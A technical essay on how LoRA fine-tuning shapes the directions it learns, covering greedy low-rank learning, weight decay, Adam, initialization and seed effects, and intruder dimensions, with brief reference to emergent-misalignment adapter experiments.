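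### What this does to a direction from a run stopped early

In this example, the loss has only one minimum, M, so both methods reach it if training goes on long enough, and they differ only in timing. But fine-tuning usually stops well before every mode has converged, so the direction a researcher extracts depends on the parameterization as well as the target.

The choice between direct and factorized training affects some kinds of vector more than others. The top singular vector of W is u₁ under both methods, so a vector read from the weights in this way would be the same, but a vector measured on real text could differ. Suppose the inputs are three times as long along v₂ as along v₁, because the second mode is weak but its trigger is common. The fully trained matrix would then push along 3u₁ + 3u₂. At t = 1.2, direct training pushes in exactly this direction, but less far. The factorized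 model pushes along 2.45u₁ + 0.30u₂, which has a cosine of 0.79 with the final direction.

Comparing the two methods at the same loss doesn't solve the problem. When direct training reaches the loss that the factorized model has at t = 1.2, it has learned 67% of each mode, so its ratio is still 3 to 1. A better check is to extract the direction at several checkpoints. In this example the gap would shrink as training continues, but a gap caused by limited expressivity would remain. For instance, a rank-1 adapter could never learn the second mode while keeping the first.

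### Low rank or small norm?

With incomplete data, many matrices reach zero loss, and the order in which modes grow can also change the final solution. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes this process for a symmetric matrix W = UUᵀ. Near zero, U follows U' = QU, where Q is minus the gradient at W = 0. The part of U along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ grows like e^(μt). If the top two eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the ratio between their parts grows like e^(2t), so a U that starts small enough becomes almost rank 1 before it affects the loss much.

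Training then settles near a local optimum among rank-1 solutions. If that solution doesn't fit the data, training adds a second mode along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient at that point, and it keeps adding modes this way until the loss reaches its minimum. Li and colleagues call this procedure greedy low-rank learning. Their result requires gradient flow, an initialization that shrinks to zero, a unique top eigenvalue at every stage, and some technical conditions after the first stage.

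So every new direction comes from a gradient, and the factorization makes the directions arrive one at a time. After the first stage, the factorization can also change the next direction, because the factorized model computes its gradient at a matrix that direct training may never visit.

The same theory refutes the nuclear-norm conjecture. Li and colleagues construct a 4-by-4 matrix with six observed entries, each equal to 1 or 100. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start instead converges to a rank-1 solution with a norm of 20,002. The overview *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the general conjecture as false, although related results hold under stronger conditions on the measurements.

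Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, went further with a case in which every norm grows without limit. The task is to fill in the missing entry w of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (w, 1) and (1, 0). Every completed matrix has determinant −1, and every reasonable norm stays bounded only if w does. Both singular values are 1 at w = 0, but they are about 10.1 and 0.1 at w = 10, so the matrix is much larger but much closer to rank 1.

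Under gradient flow from a balanced start, the determinant of a factorized matrix never changes sign, and with typical random starts it is positive half the time. In the 2×2 case here, fitting the data requires the off-diagonal entries to approach 1 and the bottom-right entry, z, to approach 0. If the determinant is positive, z times the top-left entry, w, must exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1. As z shrinks, w must therefore go to infinity. All norms then grow without limit, while the effective rank falls toward 1.

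This example is small and deliberately awkward, but it shows that "LoRA finds the smallest update that fits" is the wrong summary of the theory, even in the setting where the theory holds. A closer summary is that LoRA tends to build the update from few modes, strongest first.

### Weight decay adds an explicit preference

Part of LoRA's preference for low rank may have nothing to do with implicit bias. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights a little at every step. With ordinary gradient descent this is the same as adding a penalty on their squares. For LoRA, the penalty is

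(λ/2)(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²)

where λ sets its strength and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, use a known identity: minimizing the loss with this penalty is equivalent to minimizing it over all products X = BA of rank at most r, with the penalty λ‖X‖\*, where ‖X‖\* is the nuclear norm.

For a single mode this is school algebra. If ab = σ, then ½(a² + b²) is at least σ, with equality when a = b. For whole matrices, write X = PΣQᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Choosing B = PΣ^(1/2) and A = Σ^(1/2)Qᵀ makes ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) equal to the sum of the singular values. No other choice does better, because

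‖X‖\* = trace(PᵀBAQ) ≤ ‖B‖‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²)

The penalty therefore charges for the nuclear norm of the product, and nobody has to write that norm into the loss.

Unlike the timing effect, this one persists after convergence. In the two-mode example, a nuclear-norm penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, leaving 2.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 5 to 1. At λ = 1 the smaller mode disappears. Penalizing the squared entries of W with λ = 0.5 instead divides both singular values by 1.5, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1. In full fine-tuning, weight decay usually acts on the whole weight matrix, so it pulls the model toward zero weights. In LoRA it pulls the model back toward its pretrained state, so the same decay setting can give the two methods quite different penalties.

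LoRA multiplies BA by a scale s, so the weight update is sBA, and weight decay penalizes its nuclear norm with coefficient λ/s. Switching from the standard scale to the rank-stabilized one therefore weakens this penalty by a factor of √r, which is more than five at rank 32, even if the weight decay setting stays the same.

Strong weight decay can produce low rank. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, Kim and colleagues found that the best update had rank 749 without decay, 107 at λ = 0.001, and only 3 at λ = 0.01. Attention layers also multiply trained matrices, and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) found that weight decay significantly reduces the rank of these products. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the default decay of 0.1 left these products near full rank, and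 reducing their rank took stronger decay.

The effect of weight decay is probably small in a short fine-tuning run. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, each step shrinks B and A by one part in a million, or about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. The identity is also inexact for AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, because AdamW applies the shrinkage separately from the rescaled gradient. Setting the decay to zero would rule out this explanation.

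### Which assumptions fail for LoRA on a language model?

The most serious mismatch with LoRA is the assumption of a balanced start. LoRA starts only B at zero, so a² + b² is above zero from the first step, and a mode can start growing while its σ is still zero. If A starts large, σ' is close to a²(m − σ), which is direct training at a different speed, so the preference for large modes largely disappears.

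*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min et al., 2025) analyzes this start in a linear model with two pretrained layers, W₂W₁, and an adapter on each. When A starts small, the adapters first rotate toward the singular vectors of the change that the new task requires, and the loss falls quickly only after that. The first layer's adapter rotates at a speed proportional to the size of the required change and to how strongly the pretrained second layer passes on the direction of that change. The pretrained weights can therefore affect which directions an adapter learns fastest.

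This is closer to LoRA than the classical theory is, but it can't show where a behavior direction comes from. Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem for this starting point covers only a required change of rank one, and it assumes that the singular vectors of the change are already singular vectors of the pretrained model, which means that the model already contains the direction.

Arora and colleagues' equation holds for any sufficiently smooth loss, so it can apply to a nonlinear model. If only one matrix has an adapter, the whole frozen network can be treated as part of the loss. But the modes do not separate neatly in a language model, because the gradient's dominant directions change during training and growth in one mode can change how useful another is. With adapters on many matrices, each adapter also changes the loss for the others. Given a balanced start, the equation for σ' still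 describes one matrix at each instant, but each mode no longer has a fixed m to approach.

Kim and colleagues cover nonlinear networks and real LoRA adapters. They assume that full fine-tuning with a nuclear-norm penalty has a best solution of low rank, and that the loss is well behaved around it. They prove that if training settles in that region, it has reached either a best solution or a bad one with high rank and large weights. They also argue that the bad outcome is unlikely because LoRA's update starts at zero. This helps explain why LoRA works, but the result covers only where training can end, so we can infer little from it about a direction taken from a run stopped early.

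The squared-loss assumption matters mainly for the closed-form solutions. Language models train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the right token approaches 1, so the weights can keep growing instead of stopping at a target. Many theories assume that the factors stay bounded, but *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) reports experiments in which the low-rank bias persists even when they don't. Gradient flow is probably the mildest idealization. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) analyzes finite steps, although it starts every factor at a small multiple of the identity.

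### What Adam changes

All of this theory is about gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step and so removes much of the delay for small modes.

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, approximate Adam by sign descent, which moves every trained number at the same speed in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. With two balanced factors, each mode then follows σ' = 2√σ until it reaches its target. In the two-mode example, both modes reach σ = 1 at t = 0.9, when the smaller mode is fully learned and the larger one is a third learned.

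Training W directly with sign descent gives σ' = 1, so the two modes again grow equally until the smaller one is complete. The factorized and direct runs therefore pass through nearly the same mixtures of modes at different speeds, and the factorization no longer biases the update toward low rank. Updates from the two runs, compared at the same loss, would have a cosine near 1. But if both runs stopped when σ = 1 for each mode, their push on an input with equal parts v₁ and v₂ would have a cosine of only 0.89 with the push after full training. The two runs would agree partly because they share an optimizer, which is another reason not to attribute everything LoRA and full fine-tuning have in common to the pretrained model.

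The sign approximation ignores Adam's memory of past gradients and requires the modes to line up with the coordinates of the weight matrices, which they generally won't. Sabanayagam and Lucey also show that when gradients are small compared with ε, a constant that Adam adds to the denominator for numerical stability, small modes in the approximation grow slowly again, as they do under gradient descent. So ε, which most people leave at its default, could affect which modes appear first.

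*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) used Adam to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. Adam's solutions had an effective rank of 14.5 and a relative error of 0.57, compared with 5.4 and 0.20 for a variant that uses one shared scaling for all coordinates. In separate tests on hyperspectral images, reducing the learning rate a thousandfold did not make Adam's solution match gradient descent's. In a small transformer trained from scratch on modular addition, the changes to the attention products had an average effective rank of 17.1 under Adam and 12.3 under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

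With noisy labels, training keeps drifting among solutions even after the model fits the data. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that Adam and SGD then drift toward solutions that are flat in different senses. In deep matrix factorization, Adam's solutions generalize worse than SGD's.

These results make it harder to explain low-rank behavior in a language model by the classical theory alone. For example, Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapter added nearly parallel vectors at 40 tokens. Greedy low-rank learning would predict something like this, but much less strongly if the adapter was trained with Adam. In that case, the data or the model may be the better explanation.

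Singh also found that Adam introduces a source of variation that gradient descent doesn't. Singh trained pairs of LoRA adapters, (B, A) and (BQ, QᵀA), that started with the same product and differed only by a rotation Q, using the same data in the same order. After the first step, the products were still identical to within rounding error under SGD but already differed under Adam. On a small character-level text task, the Adam-trained products ended 0.28 apart in relative distance, although their losses on held-out text differed by less than 0.001. Two equally good adapters can thus contain noticeably different updates because of a choice of factors that has no effect on the model at the start.

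This variation probably belongs to the part of a direction that depends on the seed rather than the part that depends on the adapter. LoRA usually draws the entries of A from a Gaussian distribution, and rotating such a matrix gives an equally likely one, so retraining with new seeds already samples over these rotations. At rank 1 the problem disappears, because the only possible "rotation" flips the signs of both vectors, and Adam treats the two signs alike.

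## How does LoRA's starting point shape the direction it learns?

LoRA's random initial values for A determine which inputs the adapter responds to first, and at rank 1 they can also change the direction B learns.

### The first step of training

With G again as the gradient for the full weight matrix W, B's gradient is sGAᵀ, and A's is zero because B is. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives

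B = −ηsGAᵀ

ΔW = sBA = −ηs²GAᵀA

LoRA's first step is the first step of full fine-tuning, −ηG, multiplied on the right by s²AᵀA. He et al. describe this as compressing the gradient G through the random factor A and then decompressing it.

The compression acts only on the input side. Every column of GAᵀA is a combination of G's columns, so the output directions come from the gradient, which depends on the model and the data. The input directions, which are the rows of GAᵀA, are combinations of A's random rows.

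Take the gradient from a single token, −G = gxᵀ. Here x is the input at that token and g is the change in output that would reduce the loss fastest. The update is

ΔW = ηs²g(AᵀAx)ᵀ

The output direction of LoRA's first update is exactly g, the gradient at the layer's output, whatever the seed. The input direction is AᵀAx, which is roughly the projection of the layer's input x onto r random directions. The cosine between that projection and x is about √(r/n), where n is the dimension of x. At n = 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine is 0.014 for r = 1 and 0.08 for r = 32.

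As a result, a new adapter responds to inputs it shouldn't. Suppose y is another input, orthogonal to x and of the same length. The full fine-tuning step would have no effect on y. After the LoRA step, the push on y is proportional to Ax·Ay and the push on x to |Ax|². The first is typically 1/√r the size of the second, or 0.18 at rank 32. At rank 1, the adapter pushes on y about as hard as on x, and the random seed determines whether it pushes along g or against it. Later steps can correct this, but early in training it can give narrow data broad effects that have nothing to do with the model's concepts.

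Adam also changes the output direction. Its first step moves every entry of B by the same magnitude, so b points along the signs of g's entries instead of along g. If those entries are roughly Gaussian, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.80, and it is lower if a few large entries dominate. Full fine-tuning with Adam distorts a one-token gradient in the same way, so comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning wouldn't reveal the distortion.

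### When the seed decides the mixture

A real gradient adds up many tokens that may need different output changes. Take two:

−G = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ

At rank 1, A is a single row a, and after one step of gradient descent

b = ηs[(a·x₁)g₁ + (a·x₂)g₂]

Both g₁ and g₂ come from the model and the data, but the seed sets their weights. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal and equally long. If one seed gives a·x₁ = 0.9 and a·x₂ = 0.5, and another gives 0.4 and −1.1, the two b vectors have a cosine of −0.16. A researcher would conclude that the two runs had learned unrelated directions, although the model, the data and the method were identical.

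The overall sign of b is arbitrary, but the relative sign of its two parts matters. If x₁ and x₂ are orthogonal, b has a larger component along g₁ + g₂ than along g₁ − g₂ for half of all seeds, and a smaller one for the other half.

The seed matters less if one direction dominates the gradient. For a gradient G with two singular modes and a Gaussian a, the table shows how close b is to the stronger mode's output direction after the first step, ignoring sign.

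| Strength of the two modes | Median cosine with the stronger one | Seeds with a cosine below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.89 | 51% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.995 | 13% |

After one step, the model and the data determine b if the gradient G has one dominant output direction. If G has several of similar strength, b depends largely on the seed. Researchers can check which case applies before training by computing the singular values of G.

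A narrow dataset may produce a dominant direction because the inputs to a layer often share a large common component m. If every input x is close to m, then −G is close to (Σg)mᵀ, and b points along Σg for almost any seed.

Averaging over seeds also removes the mixture. If the entries of A have variance σ², the average of AᵀA is rσ² times the identity, so the average first update is the full fine-tuning step multiplied by s²rσ². This works for the updates ΔW but not for the b vectors, which would cancel because their signs are arbitrary.

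### Why single columns mean nothing above rank 1

At higher rank, the first step sets column j of B to −ηsGaⱼ, where aⱼ is row j of A. A rank-1 adapter starting from aⱼ would learn the same column in its first step. After that step, the columns of B in a rank-32 adapter are therefore 32 random mixtures of the same output directions, and calling one of them "the direction" would be as arbitrary as choosing one of 32 rank-1 runs with different random seeds.

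The update doesn't determine the columns of B either, since BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. For example, if M is a 45-degree rotation, the columns b₁ and b₂ become (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₂ − b₁)/√2, but the model doesn't change. The columns still span the same space, because each new column is a combination of the old ones, and M⁻¹ recovers the old columns from the new. The top singular vector of ΔW also stays the same, up to sign.

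These two objects also depend less on the seed at higher rank, because a higher rank averages over more random rows. In the 2-to-1 case above, the top output singular vector of the first update typically has a cosine of about 0.99 with the stronger direction at rank 32, compared with a median of 0.89 at rank 1. A direction that changes between seeds at rank 1 might therefore be stable at rank 32.

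The choice of M can still affect training, as it did for Singh's rotated adapters under Adam. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that it also affects training under most other optimizers, and proposes an optimizer that avoids this. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the new optimizer scored 55.5% on grade-school math problems, compared with 48.4% with Adam.

### Does later training erase the seed?

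If A never moved, the answer would be no. Take a linear model with squared loss and zero-mean inputs, let D be the weight change that the data call for, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. With a frozen, every gradient step on b lies along DΣa, so b keeps its first-step direction until training ends. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, derive the end point, which at rank 1 is

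b = DΣa / (aᵀΣa)

If the inputs vary mostly along one direction v, then Σa is close to a multiple of v for almost any a, so b is close to a multiple of Dv. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, b is a random mixture of D's output directions, no matter how long training lasts.

Freezing A lowers performance only slightly. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BART-large, a text-generation model, to summarize news articles. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, the model scored 42.9 when they trained only B, 42.4 when they trained only A, and 43.8 when they trained both with the same number of parameters. An adapter can thus perform well with a read vector set by the random seed.

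In ordinary LoRA, A starts to move at the second step. For the two-token gradient, gradient descent adds a multiple of

(b·g₁)x₁ + (b·g₂)x₂

to a. If the g's are orthogonal, b·g₁ has the same sign as a·x₁, so this step strengthens whatever response the seed happened to give. But the stronger mode grows faster, and b gradually leans toward it. The relative sign of a weaker component remains the seed's choice until the gradient changes.

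Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, prove a version of this for linear models whose required weight change has low rank. The factor that starts at zero never leaves the output space of the first full gradient. The random factor gradually lines up with the gradient's input space, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. The proof for the random factor requires it to start sufficiently small, which they note slows convergence. That proof also concerns whole subspaces, so it doesn't establish how much weight a rank-1 adapter would give each direction inside one.

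Zhu and colleagues' measurements on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, are consistent with this. When they trained on one task with five seeds, the learned B matrices spanned similar spaces across seeds, but the A matrices did not. When they trained on four different tasks from the same starting values, only the A matrices spanned similar spaces. A's space was evidently still close to its random start when training ended.

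A small change in A as a whole can greatly change its output on the training inputs. In a common LoRA setup, each row of A has 5,120 entries, which start at a typical size of about 0.008. An Adam step with a learning rate of 0.0001 changes each entry by about 1%. If the entries of an input x have typical size 1, the dot product a·x of a row a with that input starts at about 0.6. The same step can change a·x by 0.4, because the small changes to thousands of entries can all shift it in the same direction. Comparing A's norm or overall similarity before and after training would miss this.

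How far A moves also depends on the task. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) started A at small values along the main directions of the activations and measured its size after three epochs. In text classification with BERT, a small language model, the size stayed within about 5% of its starting value. In reasoning tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it grew to 5.7 times its starting value, and A was effectively using only about two of its eight directions, or fewer. The reasoning runs look like the alignment in the theory, but the classification runs are inconclusive for the reason just given.

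If training converges, the seed might not matter. Kim and colleagues' assumptions about the loss allow only one best update in the region they study, so any two seeds that reach it must end with the same ΔW. Their theorem requires the adapter's rank to be at least that of the best full fine-tuning solution. On SST-2, that solution had rank 1 only when weight decay was as strong as 0.1, so the result rarely covers rank-1 adapters. However, Singh's pairs of adapters ended with almost the same loss but clearly different updates. Either such runs stop too early, or real losses have flat directions that the assumptions exclude.

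### What if B is random instead?

An adapter also begins with no effect if A is zero and B is random. The first step is then

ΔW = −ηs²BBᵀG

and the two sides swap roles. The input side comes from the gradient, while the output side is restricted to B's random columns. At rank 1, b is just the seed, no closer to g than any other random vector.

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, show that training hardly changes a randomly initialized B in a wide model. They analyze a single adapter trained on one example with an Adam-like optimizer, and let the width n go to infinity. When A starts random, the largest stable learning rate shrinks like 1/√n, and both factors can learn. When B starts random, the largest stable rate shrinks like 1/n, and B stays at its starting value in the limit. At rank 1, B's entries start at about 1 in their setup,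 so a thousand Adam steps of 0.0001 would change each entry by at most about 0.1.

The problem would barely show up in accuracy. For RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Hayou and colleagues found 90.7% accuracy with a random A and 89.5% with a random B, after tuning the learning rate for each. Zhu and colleagues found averages of 87.7 and 87.8 over seven language tasks. An adapter can evidently perform well while writing along nearly random directions, so b isn't necessarily meaningful just because the fine-tuned model shows a trait. The widely used PEFT library starts from a random A by default, which is the safer choice for interpreting b.

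Some methods start both factors at nonzero values. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) finds that this makes LoRA less sensitive to a learning rate that is too small, and that training can correct the noise this initialization adds to the pretrained weights. But b then includes its random starting value, which researchers would have to account for before interpreting b.

A third option is to start from the gradient, as Zhang, Liu and Chen's LoRA-One does. It computes the full gradient once and sets the two factors to the gradient's top r singular vectors. At rank 1, this replaces the mixture set by the random seed with the gradient's strongest output direction. If an adapter with a random start ends up with the same direction, it probably didn't come from the seed.

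There is a catch in reading the result. LoRA-One subtracts the starting product from the frozen weights so that the model begins unchanged, and the total change from the pretrained model is therefore

ΔW = s(BA − B₀A₀)

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting factors. This can have rank 2r. A "rank-1" adapter of this kind can change the model along two output directions, and the final b shows only one of them.

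Zhang and colleagues report that LoRA-One outperformed plain LoRA by 6.9 points in math and 5.4 in coding, using rank-8 adapters on Llama 2 7B. It is less clear whether better starting directions caused these gains. A study by He and colleagues found that plain LoRA matches or beats most of its variants once its settings are tuned. Subedi and colleagues found that LoRA-One beat plain LoRA in only 6 of 30 tests with few training examples, though those tests used the same base settings across methods, which may not have suited LoRA-One.

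### Scale and learning rate

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) notes that initialization, scale (α), rank (r) and learning rate (η) jointly determine the size of the update.

Under gradient descent, LoRA's average first update is s²rσ² times the full fine-tuning step, where r is the rank and s is the adapter's scale. With the standard scale s = α/r, this factor is α²σ²/r, so it shrinks as the rank grows. With the rank-stabilized scale s = α/√r, it is α²σ², which doesn't depend on the rank.

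Under Adam, by contrast, the first push on x from a one-token gradient is proportional to s times the sum of the absolute values of the r entries of Ax. That sum grows in proportion to r, so the standard scale keeps the push constant and the rank-stabilized scale makes it grow like √r. This may be why *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* found no benefit from high ranks under the standard scale, since its main tests used AdamW. But a higher learning rate did not let rank 4 match the high-rank adapters that used the rank-stabilized scale, so the extra capacity seems to have helped.

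*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that some different combinations of settings give exactly the same run. If A is multiplied by p, B by q, and s is divided by pq, the update sBA is unchanged. Adam's step size doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients, apart from the effect of its small constant ε, so multiplying A's learning rate by p and B's by q makes the two runs match at every step. With one learning rate for both factors and no weight decay, the run therefore stays the same if A's starting values and the learning rate are doubled and s is divided by four.

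Only two combinations are left that matter:

- A's learning rate divided by the size of A's starting values, which sets how quickly A leaves its random start
- s times the size of A's starting values times B's learning rate, which sets how quickly the model's output changes at first

Raising s alone makes the model reach a given loss sooner, when A has moved less, so b should stay closer to the mixture set by the seed. Lowering the learning rate to compensate doesn't help, since it also slows A down. Rank-1 experiments on emergent misalignment can use a large scale, such as s = 256 in *An Emergent Mirage*. The algebra suggests that such adapters are the most likely to have directions that depend on the seed. A direct test would be to train several seeds at a large and a small s, stop them at the same loss, and compare how well the b vectors agree. The seed should change only A's starting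 values, because an ordinary seed also changes the order of the examples.

According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA loses more performance than full fine-tuning when batches are large, and raising the rank doesn't fix this. The primer attributes the gap to the different training dynamics of a product of matrices, which would make it a case of implicit bias rather than limited expressivity.

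### Tests of the starting subspace

Experiments by Subedi and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether A's starting directions matter. They compared random directions with the main directions of variation in the model's activations, found by PCA on the training examples. In BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, eight random directions capture about 1% of the difference between the classes' average activations. The PCA directions captured up to 84%.

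With 64 training examples, replacing the random start with the PCA start raised accuracy from 44% to 75% on news topics and from 57% to 77% on movie-review sentiment. Both versions used the same learning rates, but in the classification code the random start was about 70 times larger than the PCA start. By the argument above, a larger A moves away from its starting directions more slowly, so part of the gain may come from this difference in size.

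The advantage shrank as the number of training examples grew. The full method, which also rescales A once during training, beat plain LoRA by an average of 6.9 points with up to 64 examples, 3.2 points with 128 or 256, and 0.4 points with the full training sets. In BERT, the advantage was largest when the model's width was more than about ten times the number of examples.

The emergent-misalignment datasets are far from that range. The insecure-code and medical sets each have more examples than Qwen2.5-32B has dimensions, so the ratio is below one. If the pattern carries over, a random start should make little difference to how well an adapter learns this data. It may still affect b, because Subedi and colleagues compared accuracy, not learned directions, and adapters with different output directions can be equally accurate.

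## Does low-rank training leave marks in the weights that full fine-tuning does not?

It often does. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA tends to give a weight matrix strong new singular vectors unlike any of its original ones, and that full fine-tuning almost never does. They call these vectors intruder dimensions.

A matrix's singular vectors are the input and output directions of its modes. Pretraining leaves every matrix with thousands of modes, and fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken them, rotate them slightly, or add a new one that ranks among the strongest.

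### The cosine test

Shuttleworth and colleagues look for intruders by comparing each of the ten strongest output directions of a fine-tuned matrix with every output direction of the pretrained matrix. A fine-tuned direction is an intruder if its highest cosine similarity with any pretrained direction is below a cutoff such as 0.5.

They compare each vector with all the old ones, which matters because two modes of similar strength can swap places in the ranking. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares only vectors with the same position in the ranking, and reports that the top ones become nearly orthogonal to their old counterparts after fine-tuning. But a swap would make the cosine similarity of both pairs fall to about zero even if neither vector had changed.

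An intruder is a new singular vector of one matrix, but the model may already use that direction. The output singular vectors of a full-rank 4,096-by-4,096 matrix span the whole space, so any intruder is a combination of them. A vector with equal parts of all 4,096 has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each. If the model represents a concept along such a direction, an adapter that strongly amplified the concept could produce an intruder.

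Shuttleworth and colleagues applied the test to RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained on six text-classification tasks, and to 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that other groups had trained on math, code or instructions. LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA 2 at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on math had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

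The one exception was the LLaMA 2 models trained on code, where LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders when the comparison went beyond the top ten vectors. The paper suggests that code is so different from ordinary text that even full fine-tuning has to change the matrix's structure. The same may be true in the insecure-code experiments, which also train on code.

The number of intruders in RoBERTa barely changed across five random seeds. This count doesn't show whether the intruders pointed the same way, and the first steps of LoRA training give reasons to doubt that they did. Intruders also change direction during training, so a direction extracted from one depends on when training stopped.

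### Rank or learning rate?

Lower learning rates may explain part of the drop in intruders at high rank. In the RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues set α = 2r and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning used 0.00001. In a separate sweep at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders.

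In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept the learning rate fixed and saw the opposite trend. In Mistral-7B trained on math, 49% of the adapted matrices had an intruder at rank 8, and 91% had one at rank 256. Learning rate had an even larger effect. At rank 256, the share rose from 0% to 100% as the learning rate increased from 0.000025 to 0.0008.

Training both A and B also seems to increase the number of high-ranking intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A and trained only B, with the same rank cap, the number fell sharply. This fits the earlier theory, in which training both factors makes strong modes grow faster than weak ones. But freezing A may also have made the whole update smaller, and they did not control for its size.

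### What happens when the intruders shrink?

To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strength of the strongest one in each matrix by a factor λ between 0 and 1. They then measured the model's accuracy on the fine-tuning task and its forgetting, meaning how much worse it had become at predicting text like its pretraining data.

In a rank-256 LLaMA 2 adapter trained on math, shrinking the intruders with λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. In a control on RoBERTa, shrinking neighboring pretrained singular vectors instead increased forgetting and lowered accuracy faster than shrinking the intruders did. So the benefit doesn't come from shrinking just any strong singular vector.

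An adapter's accuracy depends more on the intruders at low rank. On MNLI, setting λ to 0.1 cut accuracy by 18.7% at rank 1 and by 5.1% at rank 8. In the rank-16 math adapter, setting λ to 0.3 cut it by 15%. The larger drop at rank 1 on MNLI isn't surprising, since a rank-1 adapter has only one mode per matrix to learn with. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss an intruder as a harmless by-product in the rank-1 adapters that interpretability researchers often study.

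Counting intruders is a fairly crude measure. *VeFA* (2025), which also found them in a larger RoBERTa model, reports that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that account for much of the update, or the reverse.

### The threshold

Xie and Alanwar derive how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Suppose that W is an n-by-n matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, largest first, and that the update is a single mode of strength θ with random input and output directions. Random directions overlap about equally with every pretrained mode, so the result depends only on the singular values. W + ΔW has a new singular value at z, above all the old ones, if

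φ(z) = 1/θ, where φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Above σ₁, φ(z) falls steadily as z grows. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1/θ is less than the value of φ just above σ₁. If z₀ is a point slightly above σ₁, the threshold is

θ\* = 1/φ(z₀)

The update creates a new mode only if it exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, it blends into the existing modes. For a rectangular matrix, the formula has an extra term but can still be computed from the pretrained singular values alone.

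For example, if the entries of a large random matrix are scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, then θ\* = 1, so an update half as strong as the strongest pretrained mode is enough. Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested a simpler condition, that the update must exceed the largest singular value, which is sufficient but not necessary.

In the same example, the cosine between the new singular vector and the update's own direction is √(1 − 1/θ²), which is 0.87 at θ = 2 but only 0.42 at θ = 1.1. So just past the threshold, the new singular vector is mostly a mixture of pretrained directions. The singular vectors of ΔW, not those of W + ΔW, therefore give the direction the adapter writes along.

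### How well does the formula predict real adapters?

Xie and Alanwar tested this prediction on 18 LoRA adapters for seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256, trained on math or general instructions. For each adapted matrix, they scaled the update up and down over a hundredfold range and recorded the first strength at which an intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the 9,840 scans.

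That figure is less impressive than it sounds because thresholds within one adapter are similar. Guessing the adapter's median every time would score 83%, though finding the median requires running the scans first. The formula also requires choosing z₀, and varying z₀ across a reasonable range typically changes the predicted threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in most of the models.

The formula's predictions about which matrices will have intruders at the adapter's normal strength are better evidence. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without from the same adapter, the formula identifies the one with the intruder 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined version, which averages two ways of choosing the spectrum's edge, was accurate to within a factor of two on 99.7% of matrices in six adapters trained by other people. Xie and Alanwar had chosen that version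 using only their own adapters.

The share of matrices with intruders varies widely between models, even with the same training recipe. Among the rank-256 adapters, it was 0% in OLMo-2, 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama, 45% in Mamba (a language model without attention) and 91% in Mistral. So whether LoRA leaves this mark depends heavily on the spectrum of the pretrained weights as well as on the adapter.

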